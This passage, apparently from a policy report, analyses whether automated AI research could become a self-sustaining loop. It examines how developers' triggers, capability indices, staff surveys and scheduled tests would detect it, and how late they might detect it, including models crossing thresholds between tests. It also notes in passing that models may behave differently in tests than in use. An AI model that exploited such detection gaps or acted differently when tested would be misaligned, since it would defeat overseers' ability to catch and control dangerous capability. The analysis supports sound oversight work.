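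The ratio r determines whether the loop accelerates, but how quickly it accelerates depends on the difference λ − β, so an estimate of r alone leaves much of the timing uncertain. With λ = 1 and β = 0.67, r is again 1.5, yet each doubling takes 21% less time than the last, and the pace doubles after 2.4 months instead of 3.9.

### Partial automation

The table describes a loop that no longer needs people. A trigger is supposed to fire earlier, while people still do some of the research and are the slowest part of it.

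Suppose that a share f of the work, counted in the hours people used to spend on it, now takes no time at all. The rest takes as long as before. Each researcher can then get through at most

> 1 / (1 − f)

times as much work. Automating 50% of the work at most doubles research labour, 80% gives five times as much, and 90% gives ten. Programmers know the same rule as Amdahl's law, which limits how much a computer gains from speeding up one part of a program. Eth and Davidson reach the same figure from another direction: when AI can do 95% of the tasks, researchers crowd onto the remaining 5%, which then gets 20 times as much effort as before.

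These are upper limits, since real AI systems take time to run and people have to check their output. The effect on the pace of progress is even smaller, because the growth model raises labour to the power λ.

| Share of research work automated | Research labour, at most | Pace of software progress at λ = 0.6, at most |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1× | 1× |
| 50% | 2× | 1.5× |
| 80% | 5× | 2.6× |
| 90% | 10× | 4× |
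| 95% | 20× | 6× |

Suppose a company automates another ten percentage points of its original work every year, and ignore for now that ideas get harder to find. The pace of software progress doubles late in the seventh year, when 68% of the work is automated. It triples a year and a half later, at 84%, and quadruples about seven months after that, at 90%. Someone tracking only the pace of progress would see little change for six years and then what looked like a sudden acceleration, even though automation had advanced at the same rate throughout.

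Thresholds based on the pace of progress are therefore reached late in automation. In Anthropic's 9-fold and 81-fold example, doubling overall progress without extra hardware requires tripling the normal pace of algorithmic progress. At λ = 0.6, this means automating about 84% of the research. Forethought likewise estimated that a tripled pace would probably require AI to automate more than 75% of AI research tasks. A fivefold pace, the multiple in OpenAI's lagging indicator, would require about 93% if it came from software alone, only nine percentage points above the 84% for Anthropic's threshold.

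A fixed schedule also leaves out the fact that better AI automates more tasks. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) includes this effect in a model of the loop. In this model, when the technology level rises by 1%, AI supplies η% more research per unit of computing power, and the share of tasks that only people can do shrinks by μ%.

In the simple formula above, a human-only share that shrinks by μ% raises the ceiling on labour by roughly μ%. Labour can then grow no faster than A^μ, and the loop accelerates only if λ × μ is larger than β. With λ = 0.6 and β = 0.4, μ would have to exceed two-thirds. If it did, progress could become self-sustaining while people were still doing some of the research, and a safety policy that treats full automation as the start of the loop would place the start too late. The model in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*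 leaves out one of the main limits on the loop's speed, shortages of computing power for experiments and training.

### Estimates of r

Eth and Davidson define r as the number of times software doubles whenever cumulative research effort on it doubles. If software doubles every nine months and cumulative effort every eighteen, r is 2. Researchers can estimate r before AI research is automated, because human research should show the same diminishing returns. They need a record of how fast some kind of software has improved and a count of the people who worked on it.

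The best record comes from image recognition between 2012 and 2022, when the computation needed to train a system to a given standard halved about every nine months. Epoch AI measured research effort by counting the people who wrote papers on both computer vision and deep learning. Its median estimate of r was 1.4, with a 5th to 95th percentile range of 0.8 to 2.4. Central estimates for other fields were 0.8 for computer chess, 1.1 for linear programming, 1.6 for the data efficiency of reinforcement learning and 3.5 for programs that solve logical satisfiability problems. Eth and Davidson add a cruder estimate for algorithms in general. The median class of algorithm improved by 28% a year on large problems, while the number of American programmers and computer science graduates grew by about 7% a year, which gives an r of about 4. They advise readers to treat this estimate with even more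 caution than the others.

They then adjust r upwards. Gains from better training algorithms multiply with gains made after training, such as those from fine-tuning and tools built around the model, and counting these later gains might double r. Efficiency figures also leave out improvements that let AI do new things, and counting those might double r again. Their best guess for r is about 1 to 4.

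The argument depends a good deal on these adjustments. The image recognition range includes values of r below 1, at which the loop dies out, and it rises fully above 1 only after adjusting for two factors that nobody has measured. The number of authors is also a weak measure of research effort if the average researcher became better or worse over the decade. The two adjustments are in a sensible direction, however, because the raw data leave out real sources of progress. The evidence favours an r above 1 but does not establish it.

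Eth and Davidson assume that software doubles in one month when AI first takes over the research. If r = 3, progress speeds up, and the next four doublings take 19, 12, 7.6 and 4.8 days. If r = 0.7, progress slows, and they take 41, 55, 74 and 100 days. Software still improves about thirtyfold in a little under a year, which is perhaps comparable to total AI progress in 2025, including better and larger hardware. In a more extreme case, where the first doubling takes three days and r = 0.9, progress slows from about five years' worth at the 2025 rate in the first year to about a year and a half's worth in the second.

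So a trigger that waits for proof of a self-sustaining loop could fail to fire during a dangerous year. Eth and Davidson conclude that if the loop does sustain itself, the first systems to fully automate AI research could produce dramatically more advanced ones within months, even with fixed computing power.

Training time might prevent doublings measured in days. If each new generation takes three months to train, software cannot produce a new generation every few days, whatever r is. Eth and Davidson reply that companies could use efficiency gains to shorten training runs instead of enlarging them. Some software improvements, such as better tools around a finished model, also need no retraining. These points weaken the objection, but doublings that fast still depend on researchers shortening training runs as quickly as they improve everything else.

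How far the loop could go is even less certain than its speed. In *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, Davidson and Houlden (2025) ran a simulation that drew its inputs at random from ranges they chose. To set the range for the ultimate limit on software, they interviewed people about how far efficiency could improve beyond that of the human brain, and had others review the results. One of the two later agreed with a reader that this range was too narrow and that a wider one would make very dramatic outcomes more likely.

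### Do experiments need more hardware?

All these estimates of r attribute to researchers progress that growing hardware also made possible. As the number of AI researchers rose, they also had more chips for testing their ideas. A software-only loop would add researchers but no chips, so if progress needs both, estimates based on past data overstate the loop's strength.

Economists use the elasticity of substitution, written σ (sigma), to measure how easily one input can replace another. If σ is above 1, researchers can make up for fewer experiments with more careful thought, for instance by choosing better experiments or running smaller ones. If σ is below 1, a shortage of either input limits how much the other can contribute.

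Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, derive the condition for the loop to accelerate in each case. When σ is above 1, the condition is λ > β, as before. When σ is exactly 1, labour counts for only part of the research effort, and the condition becomes λ(1 − γ) > β, where γ is the weight of computing power in research. With λ = 0.6 and β = 0.4, γ would have to be below one-third. When σ is below 1, the loop accelerates only if β is negative, which means ideas get easier to find as software improves. Whitfill and Wu think this is fairly implausible, since progress would then have accelerated even with a constant number of human researchers.

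The estimate of σ comes from the spending decisions of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and the Chinese developer DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024, a total of 27 company-years. Over this period, computation became much cheaper relative to researchers' pay. A company that can easily replace people with computing power should have responded by using far more of it per employee, so the size of the response gives σ.

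Their baseline model puts σ at 2.58, which means the two inputs are easy substitutes. Their second model counts experiments instead of raw computing power, on the assumption that researchers can only trust experiments run at close to the size of the largest current models. As those models grew, the price of an experiment rose faster than wages. The second estimate of σ is −0.10. A negative σ makes no economic sense, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero, which would mean that extra researchers add nothing without extra experiments.

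The same 27 data points therefore support a runaway loop under one reasonable assumption and rule it out under another. The data are also weak. The employee numbers include sales and operations staff, and many of the salaries come from job advertisements and pay websites. Whitfill and Wu had a reported ratio of research to training computation only for OpenAI in 2024, and they applied it to every company and year. This assumption matters most for the second model, because it sets in advance how many large experiments each company could run. They say this estimate could be badly wrong if the ratio changed much over time.

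For 2024, Whitfill and Wu took OpenAI's research computation to be one-third of its training computation. Epoch AI later estimated that experiments used 90% of OpenAI's research and development computation that year and final training runs used 10%. The two figures may define research differently, and a constant error would not affect σ, but the gap shows how little outsiders know about OpenAI's research computation. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* describes Whitfill and Wu's findings on substitution as inconclusive, and both are among its nine authors.

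Eth and Davidson reply to the hardware objection by noting that better algorithms have reduced the compute needed for experiments in the past, so fixed hardware could run more and more of them. But the same algorithms also make the frontier model more powerful. Whitfill and Wu point out that if experiments have to keep up with that model, efficiency gains raise the effective compute each experiment needs as fast as they raise the supply, so the number of worthwhile experiments stays the same.

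The loop could escape this if AI became better at drawing conclusions from small experiments. A researcher who can predict the behaviour of a full-sized model from a test one-thousandth as large can run a thousand tests with the computation of one full-sized test. This skill could change the conditions for the loop only if it improves along with the software. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) similarly argues that a software-driven explosion appears impossible if experiments need proportionally more computation as frontier training runs grow, and that nobody has established whether they do.

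A related dispute is over whether better algorithms depend on growing hardware. A 2025 study by Gundlach and colleagues, which Cunningham and colleagues discuss at length, found that algorithms for the first stage of training had improved about 2.5-fold a year for frontier-sized models but only 1.5-fold for small ones. Some of the best-known improvements may therefore help only when the training run is large. In the extreme case, a company that stopped buying hardware would soon have better algorithms than it could use, and capabilities would stall. But researchers may have favoured such algorithms because hardware was growing. If that growth stopped, they would have good reason to look for methods that work well on small training runs, as university laboratories already do.

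Experiments could provide better evidence, as Anson Ho of Epoch AI and Whitfill argued in a 2025 article, *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*. Cunningham and colleagues propose that a company give its teams randomly chosen amounts of labour and computing power and compare their progress. A cheaper version would be to ask managers how much more they would achieve with twice the researchers, twice the computing power, or both. Until a company publishes such results, confident claims about hardware on either side of the debate go beyond the evidence.

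### Is the feedback strong enough yet?

Cunningham and colleagues avoid some of this uncertainty in their calculation for September 2026. They use the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines many benchmarks into one score per model. They ask how much research effort it takes to gain one more point, and how much research effort a model that is one point better adds.

To estimate how much research effort one ECI point takes, they looked at how scores rise with training computation. The ECI goes up by about 6.5 points each time computation grows by a factor of about 2.7, and they assume that an equal gain in algorithmic efficiency has the same effect, so one point takes about 15% more efficiency. The main research inputs, people and hardware for experiments, have grown about threefold a year, as fast as algorithmic efficiency. On these figures, 1% more research effort yields 1% more efficiency,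 so their equivalent of r is 1. One point therefore takes about 15% more research effort, and the loop sustains itself if gaining that point raises research effort by more than 15%.

The productivity gain from each point is much harder to measure. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025. At that time, studies had not shown that AI made engineers faster overall. By April 2026, Anthropic's staff estimated in a survey that Claude made them about four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9% per point, since 1.09^16 is close to 4. This is below the 15% threshold, and Cunningham and colleagues conclude that AI progress is probably not yet self-sustaining.

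They consider the fourfold figure very likely an overestimate, with good reason. Under the formula for partial automation, a fourfold gain would mean that Claude had relieved its users of three-quarters of their work. Yet Anthropic rated Claude as leading only 26% of its research in August, though help with the remaining tasks also saves time. In a METR survey, technical workers reported gains of 1.4 to 2 times. A doubling over 16 points would be about 4% per point, well below the threshold. Labour is also only one input to research, so even an accurate productivity figure would overstate the gain in total effort.

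The threshold is less certain. It depends on a 2024 estimate that algorithms improve threefold a year, which covers only the first stage of training. Cunningham and colleagues also list a 2026 estimate by Ho of tenfold a year for all stages combined. With that figure and everything else unchanged, r is about 2.1 and the threshold falls to about 7% per point, which is below the 9% estimate.

Other data suggest a higher threshold. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computing used to run its own coding agents had grown 100-fold in six months. If total research inputs are growing much faster than threefold a year, each unit of effort produces less progress than assumed in the calculation, and the threshold rises.

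An average over 16 points can also hide a rising trend. Cunningham and colleagues observe that the step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 helped researchers far more than the step from GPT-1 to GPT-2, and the latest points may give back more than 9%, so they do not rule out a self-sustaining acceleration in the near future. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* also judges that productivity gains have not reached the necessary level but that newer systems are probably approaching it. The trend in this number is more useful for setting a trigger than its value in any one month. The calculation also leaves out the money that better AI earns, which pays for more chips and strengthens the feedback.

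Evidence about the quality of AI's research is mixed too. Anthropic compared Claude's research decisions with those of its human researchers. The Claude models of 2025 did better half the time, and Mythos Preview, a model from April 2026, did better 64% of the time. By contrast, METR had AI agents look for ways to speed up the training of NanoGPT, a small language model. People spend about $2,500 for each 1% of speed-up on this task. The agents found their first improvements cheaply, but their progress levelled off after a few thousand dollars per run. Cunningham and colleagues compare the agents to apple-pickers who quickly strip the low branches and then gain little from searching longer. The agents' cost curve comes from a single run, so it may not hold for other tasks or newer models.

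Forecasters disagreed even before these results. In a small METR study from August 2025, experts and superforecasters (people with exceptional forecasting records) estimated the chance that effective compute would be growing three times as fast by 2029. The median estimate was 20% among experts and 8% among superforecasters. In May 2026, Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark gave a 60% chance that an AI system able to build its own successor would exist by the end of 2028. Such a system could exist without effective compute growing that fast if hardware held progress back.

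AI may also speed up some parts of the work long before others. Suppose training a model has two steps that each use half the computation, and AI can improve only one of them. Total efficiency can then at most double, however much AI improves that step. Cunningham and colleagues call such a limited speedup a growth spurt. They think spurts are likely and expect them to begin in work whose results are easy to check, such as making existing code run faster.

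Similarly, they think AI might improve quickly at coding, mathematics and other tasks with clear right answers, and much more slowly elsewhere. A company would then see its algorithms improve faster and faster while the overall capabilities in Anthropic's threshold rose much less. To the company, the first months of a growth spurt would look much like the start of a self-sustaining loop. It could tell them apart only when progress on the easier tasks ran out, or when AI began to speed up progress on the harder ones too.

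## How acceleration is measured, and how late the evidence comes

A growth spurt and a self-sustaining loop both begin with faster research, so a company first has to notice the speed-up. Testing a new model gives the quickest but least direct evidence, because a test can produce a score within days but measures only the model's performance on a fixed set of tasks. The trend in a capabilities index is much closer to the condition in Anthropic's threshold, but it takes months to become clear.

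### Research tests and time horizons

Companies can give a new model research tasks before anyone uses it for real work. In CORE-Bench, for example, the model receives the code and data behind a published paper and has to reproduce the results. According to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, models succeeded about 20% of the time in 2024 and had saturated the benchmark fifteen months later, meaning that the best models scored too close to the maximum for the benchmark to separate them.

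When a benchmark saturates, researchers replace it with a harder one, and the scores on the two are not comparable. METR's time horizon avoids this problem by measuring every task's difficulty by how long it takes a human. As Second Thoughts' *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It* explains, METR combined three sets of tasks, from single steps that take between 1 and 30 seconds to research problems on which experts can make progress in eight hours. It then fitted a curve to each model's results, showing how the chance of success falls as tasks get longer. A model's time horizon is the task length at which that chance is 50%.

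The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours* gives the model's time horizon as 4 hours 49 minutes at 50% success, but only 27 minutes at 80%. The longer horizon does not mean that the model can stand in for a researcher for five hours. If half the results are wrong, a researcher has to check all of them, which uses up much of the time saved.

Time-horizon measurements have also reached their ceiling. METR found that Claude Mythos Preview could work for "at least" 16 hours, about the most METR could measure without new tasks. If horizons doubled every four months, a model's horizon would grow from 16 hours to 64 in eight months, and the test would return "at least 16" throughout. A trigger for automated research most needs evidence in this range, where tasks grow from a couple of days' work into small projects. Longer tasks are slow and expensive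 to add because somebody has to pay experts to complete each one to find out how long it takes.

Forethought proposes using tests only to rule out a large acceleration, not to estimate its size. Such a test has to be easy enough that a model able to triple the pace of software progress would almost certainly pass. A company might set ten research tasks and argue that a model that cannot do five of them without help will not accelerate research much. Once models pass, the company can no longer use the test to rule out a large acceleration, and it has to write a harder test or find another kind of evidence. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, judges in *When AI Builds AI* that existing evidence, including benchmarks, is insufficient for measuring or forecasting the automation of AI research. Models may also behave differently in tests than in ordinary use, which makes any score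 less certain.

### Controlled trials

The most convincing way to measure AI's effect on productivity is a randomised trial, in which people do a randomly chosen set of their tasks with AI and the rest without it. METR ran one with open-source software developers in early 2025. The developers thought AI had made them about 20% faster, but it had made them about 20% slower. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, attributes this partly to their inexperience with AI tools.

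The result is weak evidence about the models of late 2026, but it still matters for surveys, because these developers had just done the work themselves and got the direction of the effect wrong. A company that relied on their impressions would have recorded an acceleration when there was a slowdown.

METR repeated the study with newer tools and published the results in February (METR, 2026). Developers from the first trial took 18% less time with AI (confidence interval from 38% less to 9% more), equivalent to about 22% more work per hour (1/0.82 = 1.22). Newly recruited developers took 4% less time (from 15% less to 9% more). Both intervals include no effect, but METR concluded that the AI of late 2025 probably did speed developers up.

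METR also thought the true effect could be much larger, because the trial had started to miss the people and tasks that AI helped most. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) describes developers leaving tasks out of the study because they expected AI to speed them up. A trial needs people to do some tasks without AI, and fewer will agree to that as AI becomes more useful.

Many developers also now run several AI agents at once, which makes the usual measure, time per task, misleading. Suppose a task takes two hours by hand and three with AI, but the developer runs four AI tasks at once. Measured by time per task, the work is 50% slower with AI, but the developer finishes four tasks in three hours instead of eight, about 2.7 times as fast. METR has looked at alternatives, including automated analysis of coding agents' transcripts.

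A company could run better trials on its own staff, since it can tell employees which tools to use. But it would have to take its best tools away from some researchers for weeks while racing other companies, and the results would apply to models it may have replaced by the time the trial ends.

### Staff surveys and code counts

Surveys are faster. A company can ask its researchers how much more they get done with AI and have an answer within a week. In spring 2026, the median answer at Anthropic was about four times as much. The developer trial is one reason to distrust such figures, and a survey's design can be another. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026) examined an earlier staff survey that Anthropic had used in its February 2026 risk report. METR objected to the sample size, the framing of the questions, and how finely they distinguished between answers,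 and concluded that the results provided little evidence about the overall level of risk.

Repeated surveys are more useful than single ones. If people overestimate their gains by a similar amount each time, the change between two surveys still indicates whether the gains are growing. But as people get used to AI, they may become better judges of it or more enthusiastic about it, and the survey alone cannot show which has happened.

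Counting output avoids asking anyone's opinion. Anthropic reported that in the second quarter of 2026 its contributors merged eight times as much code per day as in 2021–24. Kwa tried to work out what this implies for research as a whole. He assumes that researchers used to spend half their time on code, and that the value of their research depends on code and on everything else in equal measure. If code output rises by a factor M and nothing else changes, research output rises by

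> M^0.5, which for M = 8 is about 2.8

He then checks whether the estimate changes if extra code is a better or worse substitute for other work, and it stays between about 2.75 and 3.1 across the range he tests. If extra code were of little use without more thinking and planning, researchers would have moved time away from coding, and an eightfold rise in code would mean that AI had made each hour of coding more than 20 times as productive. If extra code could easily replace other work, researchers would now be coding nearly all day, and the gain per hour would be much smaller.

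The weaker assumption is that a line of code is worth as much as it used to be. In METR's 2025 trial, developers wrote between 1.2 and 2.6 times as many lines per task when they could use AI. Kwa takes a value in the middle, which reduces the eightfold rise to about 4.4-fold. When he also allows for AI speeding up routine code more than important code, the gain in research output falls to around twofold. People may also write code they would never have bothered to write by hand, such as a tool that draws a diagram of a project's tasks. Kwa's central estimate is about 2.5-fold, though some of his colleagues at METR disagree with his assumptions.

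Epoch AI has tried to measure output from outside OpenAI, using the public code of the company's coding agent, Codex. For each change, three AI models estimated how long an experienced engineer would need to reproduce it without AI. On a small but growing share of working days, a single contributor produced more than 24 hours' worth of work by this measure. That is good evidence of faster engineering, as long as the models' time estimates are roughly right. But it covers only one product and doesn't measure the choice of experiments or the quality of ideas.

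### The share of research that AI does

Companies can also record which parts of their research AI does. The Epoch AI project that produced the AL0 to AL5 scale also divided AI research into six broad categories and more than sixty tasks. Anthropic used the scale for its R&D Automation Index, and OpenAI used the categories to sort the work of its coding agents.

Mint reports that Anthropic built its index from internal records such as Slack messages. The jump in Claude's share from less than 1% to 26% partly reflects the scale's threshold for "leading". One level lower, at AL3, AI can already do large parts of a task under close human direction. If many tasks were just below the threshold in February, a modest improvement in the model could have moved them all across it.

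The index can also rise without saving anybody time. Suppose people do all of a team's 100 tasks, and the team then adds 35 small jobs that it would have skipped without AI. If AI leads all the new jobs, it leads 26% of the team's 135 tasks, but the original 100 take as long as before. To estimate a speed-up, a company needs to know how many hours people used to spend on the tasks that AI has taken over. Even if people used to do all of the work in Anthropic's 26%, and it now took no time at all, that alone would raise research labour by at most 35% (1/0.74 = 1.35). Help with the remaining tasks could add more, but the index does not measure how much.

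Press reports have made such figures harder to interpret. Ghaffary wrote in *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development* that Claude leads 26% of the work and collaborates on about 90%, which adds up to more than 100%. In Mint's account, the 90% includes both the work Claude leads and the work it collaborates on.

OpenAI measured agents' working time instead. *Research acceleration* (OpenAI, 2026) reports 3.1 agent-workdays for every workday of human labour in OpenAI's research organisation by mid-August, up from less than one before June. An agent-workday is eight hours of running time, so the ratio amounts to about 25 hours of agent time per human workday, or roughly one agent running around the clock for each person at work. *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* (Kahn, 2026) described this as more than three days of "research output" per human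 day. But the ratio measures only how long the agents ran, so eight hours spent on a failed approach count as much as eight hours spent finding a better algorithm.

Several of OpenAI's other measures are closer to research. The number of experiments per active experimenter reached its highest level since tracking began in January 2025, although OpenAI noted that it also had much more computing power by then. Agents succeeded more often at tasks of several lengths, but people still had to step in at least once in over half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours. These success rates leave out tasks whose outcome was unclear, which may include some of the hardest. High-level planning remained a tiny fraction of what the agents wrote. OpenAI expects overall progress to rise more slowly than these figures.

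These are good leading indicators in that they are available early. Both companies published their August figures in September, far sooner than a trial or a series of new models could have provided evidence. The figures are a reason to examine the pace of research more closely, but they do not measure it.

### From productivity to progress

A trigger set at doubled progress needs a further conversion, even if a company knows exactly how much more productive its researchers are. In the growth model, the pace of software progress rises with research labour to the power λ, so to double the pace, labour has to rise by

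> 2^(1/λ), which for λ = 0.6 is about 3.2

Doubling overall progress takes even more. Like Anthropic's 9-fold example, the last column of the table assumes that hardware and algorithms normally contribute equally to progress and that the hardware supply keeps growing as before.

| Research labour | Pace of software progress | Pace of overall progress |
|---|---|---|
| 1.4× | 1.2× | 1.1× |
| 2× | 1.5× | 1.3× |
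| 2.5× | 1.7× | 1.4× |
| 3.2× | 2× | 1.5× |
| 4× | 2.3× | 1.6× |
| 6.2× | 3× | 2× |

On these assumptions, Kwa's estimate of 2.5 implies about 1.4 times the normal overall pace, and the fourfold gain in Anthropic's survey implies about 1.6 times. Researchers could therefore be right that AI had transformed their work while the company was still well short of its threshold. In April 2026, Anthropic said that AI's effect on its pace of progress was "well short of" a sustained doubling. Kwa points out that its researchers could still be more than twice as productive. Anthropic has not published how it reached its conclusion.

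Kwa's own conversion uses an exponent of 0.55 for labour, from the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt, and 0.45 for research computing power. Doubling the pace of research progress then takes 3.52 times the labour, which Kwa thinks would basically require AI to automate more than 90% of coding. In July 2026, he guessed that this could happen within about a year.

The exponent λ is uncertain. Doubling software progress would take a 2.4-fold rise in labour if λ were 0.8, and a 5.7-fold rise if it were 0.4. Even a perfect measurement of productivity would therefore leave the pace of progress in doubt, so a company that wants to know whether progress has doubled also has to look at its models.

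### The slope of a capabilities index

The rate of progress is the slope of a capabilities index over time. *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*, a summary of the method that Anthropic adopted, explains that the method relies on item response theory, a statistical technique that places models and benchmarks on the same scale based on which models do well on which tests. Not every model has to take every test, and old and new benchmarks can be joined into one scale as long as some models have taken both.

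The main drawback is the delay. Suppose a company's scores have risen by 15 points a year and the pace suddenly doubles to 30. The company finishes a model every two months, and each model typically scores about 2 points above or below the trend. After two months, the score should have risen by 5 points instead of 2.5, but nobody could distinguish that difference from luck.

More models make the slope more precise. Its standard error, which is the typical size of the error in the estimate, is

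> scatter / √(sum of squared distances from the average date)

With models at months 0, 2 and 4, the average date is month 2, and the models are 2, 0 and 2 months from it. The squares of these distances add up to 8, so the standard error is 2/√8 = 0.71 points a month, or 8.5 points a year. The change to be detected is 15 points a year, or 1.8 standard errors. Researchers usually want at least 2 standard errors before they treat a result as more than chance.

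| Months since the change | Models scored | Expected gain at the old pace | Expected gain at the new pace | Standard error, points a year | Change in standard errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 2.5 | 5 | 17 | 0.9 |
| 4 | 3 | 5 | 10 | 8.5 | 1.8 |
| 6 | 4 | 7.5 | 15 | 5.4 | 2.8 |
| 8 | 5 | 10 | 20 | 3.8 | 4.0 |

So the doubling takes about half a year to become clear, and even then chance variation can hide it. A company that waits for a difference of 2 standard errors has roughly a 40% chance of noticing the acceleration at four months and an 80% chance at six. At six months, the estimated pace would typically be 30 points a year, give or take about 11. This is enough to show that progress has accelerated, but the true pace could be anywhere from 1.3 to 2.7 times the old one. Telling a doubling apart from a 50% increase takes about eight months.

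The example simplifies the company's task by assuming that it knows the old pace exactly and knows when the pace changed. If the company has to estimate the date of the change from the same scores, the date it chooses can determine the result. When Anthropic analysed Mythos Preview in April 2026, it tried more than one starting point for the new trend. Starting at Claude Opus 4.5 gave an estimate that progress was 1.86 times as fast as before. Starting at Opus 4.6, which came out only two months before Mythos Preview, gave 4.28 times, but left very few scores for estimating the new slope.

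A gradual acceleration is even harder to see at first. If the pace rose steadily from 15 to 30 points a year over twelve months, progress would be 50% faster after six months, but the latest model would score less than 2 points above the old trend, which is within the scatter of a single score. Training adds another delay. If the final training run takes three months, the new model may contain few ideas from those months, so its score mostly reflects earlier research.

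A company can shorten the wait by scoring models more often. With one model a month instead of one every two months, the change reaches 2 standard errors at about four months. Reducing the scatter in scores helps more. If scores varied by only 1 point, three models over four months would put the change at 3.5 standard errors. But some of the scatter comes from real differences between models, which running more tests on each model does not remove.

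Forethought's proposed warning sign also trades speed for certainty. It requires three years' worth of software progress, at the 2020–23 pace, within 18 months, with measurements every two months. The long window is meant to rule out a fluke. But the sign would appear only 18 months after a sudden doubling in the pace of progress, or 12 months after a tripling. Where AI is very likely the cause, Forethought would accept one year's progress in six months, which shortens those delays to six and three months.

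Different indices can also give different slopes for the same models. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Todd compared Anthropic's index with Epoch AI's and found no clear explanation for the gap between them. His best guess is that Anthropic's includes more coding and agentic tasks, in which a model completes many steps on its own, while Epoch AI's depends more on difficult mathematics. He would watch Anthropic's more closely because agentic coding matters more for starting a feedback loop. That choice is sensible for an early warning, but a limited growth spurt would also show up first in coding.

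A more basic problem is that a trigger defined as a doubling assumes every point on the scale represents the same gain in capability. Item response theory can rank AI models, but whether a rise from 150 to 160 is as large as one from 140 to 150 depends on the tests and the statistical model. If points become harder to gain near the top of the scale, a steady slope could hide an acceleration.

Outsiders face a further delay because they usually see only released models. METR could include unreleased ones when it estimated in November that Anthropic's scores had grown at 1.9 times the earlier rate (confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*). Mowshowitz notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that someone with data only on public models could still argue that Mythos Preview was a single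 jump and that the rate had otherwise not changed.

### Separating AI's contribution from hardware and staff

A steeper slope shows that progress is faster, but not why. The company may have bought more chips, hired more researchers or found one unusually good idea. Anthropic's threshold counts a doubling only if much of it plausibly comes from automated research. The company therefore has to estimate how fast it would have progressed without AI, which nobody can observe.

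Training computation is the easiest cause to check, because companies know how much they used for each model. In the figures Cunningham and colleagues used, the ECI rises by about 6.5 points each time training computation grows 2.7-fold. If a company's training computation normally triples each year but grows sixfold in one year, the extra doubling accounts for about 4.5 points. This would explain less than a third of an increase from 15 to 30 points a year.

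Hardware for experiments is harder to account for, because it makes researchers more productive, as AI does. Kwa uses Greenblatt's exponents to show how large the effect could be. If computing power for research triples in a year, the pace of research rises about 1.6-fold (3^0.45). If it grows eightfold over two years while AI makes researchers 3.52 times as productive, research goes 5.1 times as fast, with hardware multiplying the pace by about 2.5 and AI by 2. A company that counted only AI's contribution would have only just reached a doubling when research was moving five times as fast.

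There is no single correct way to divide that fivefold increase between AI and hardware. If the old pace is 1, the new pace is 5.1. It would have been 2.5 without AI and 2 without the extra hardware, so AI added 2.6 of the 4.1 increase and hardware added 3.1. These contributions add up to more than the total increase because AI and hardware each make the other more valuable. A company could therefore honestly attribute most of the acceleration to either. Sales of AI products also pay for new chips, so some of the hardware growth is an effect of better AI.

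Hiring raises similar problems. A company can count its new researchers, but they may be less experienced than its existing ones or work mainly on new products. A good idea can also raise the slope for a year, whether it came from a person or an AI system. Records of who proposed and tested an idea would help, but when people and agents work together all day, the records may not separate their contributions.

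Randomised trials would be the natural way to settle the question, and Forethought recommends them along with staff surveys. METR's experience suggests that trials will become harder to run just as they become most important, because people who depend on AI do not want to work without it. Surveys would still be possible, but staff estimates are unreliable. Even a company with all the internal data may have only a rough answer. When METR published its findings in November, Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish wrote, in the statement ETV Bharat carried, that AI was speeding up the company's research but that "it's hard to say exactly how much."

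The wording of a trigger can reduce this problem. "Plausible" is a low standard of proof, and a company that takes it literally could declare Anthropic's threshold met before knowing exactly how much of the acceleration came from AI and how much from hardware. Forethought goes further and would have a company pause, at least temporarily, once it observes three years of progress in 18 months. The company would work out the cause during the pause, so the investigation would not delay it.

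## How often developers check, and which models they check

Companies measure acceleration through scheduled tests of their models. If a model crosses a threshold the day after a test, the company may not detect it until the next one, which can be months later. Detection time also depends on which models the company tests, since the models doing its research may not be the ones it sells.

### Testing by the calendar or by effective compute

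A company can test its models at fixed intervals or each time effective compute grows by a set factor. In its first policy, from 2023, Anthropic promised to do both, testing every three months and after every fourfold increase in effective compute, even in the middle of a training run. The three-month tests would catch gains from fine-tuning and better tools, which can make a finished model more capable without another large training run.

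Tests scheduled by growth in compute become more frequent when progress speeds up, while tests scheduled every six months do not. On Anthropic's illustrative baseline of 9-fold growth a year, a fourfold increase takes 7.6 months. At double that pace it takes 3.8 months, and at five times the pace it takes between six and seven weeks.

Effective compute has to be estimated from a model's performance, and in version 2.2 of its policy, from May 2025, Anthropic still called this an open research question. It had no measure for gains made after the first stage of training, so it used elapsed months for those instead. Automated research could well produce such gains early on, because they don't require a new training run. A schedule based on compute might then miss much of the acceleration, and the time-based checks would be needed to detect it.

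### The safety buffer

Under either schedule, a model can pass a threshold between tests. A safety buffer is meant to prevent this. The company designs its test to give a warning below the capability level it is worried about, by a margin larger than the capability growth it expects before the next test.

Anthropic aimed for a buffer of six times effective compute, with tests every fourfold increase. If the dangerous level is 600 units of effective compute, the warning threshold is 100. A model tested at 99 units would not trigger a warning, but the next test, at 396 units, would. The company would then have to finish its tests before effective compute grew another 1.5-fold (600/396) and reached the dangerous level.

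| Pace of progress | Time between tests (4-fold growth) | Time left after the second test begins (1.5-fold growth) |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 7.6 months | 2.2 months |
| Double | 3.8 months | 1.1 months |
| Fivefold | 1.5 months | 2 weeks |

Version 2.2 allowed about a month for comprehensive tests and the decision that followed. At double the baseline pace, that month would only just fit into the time left. At five times the baseline pace, the model would pass the dangerous level halfway through the tests, unless the company had paused training when the tests began.

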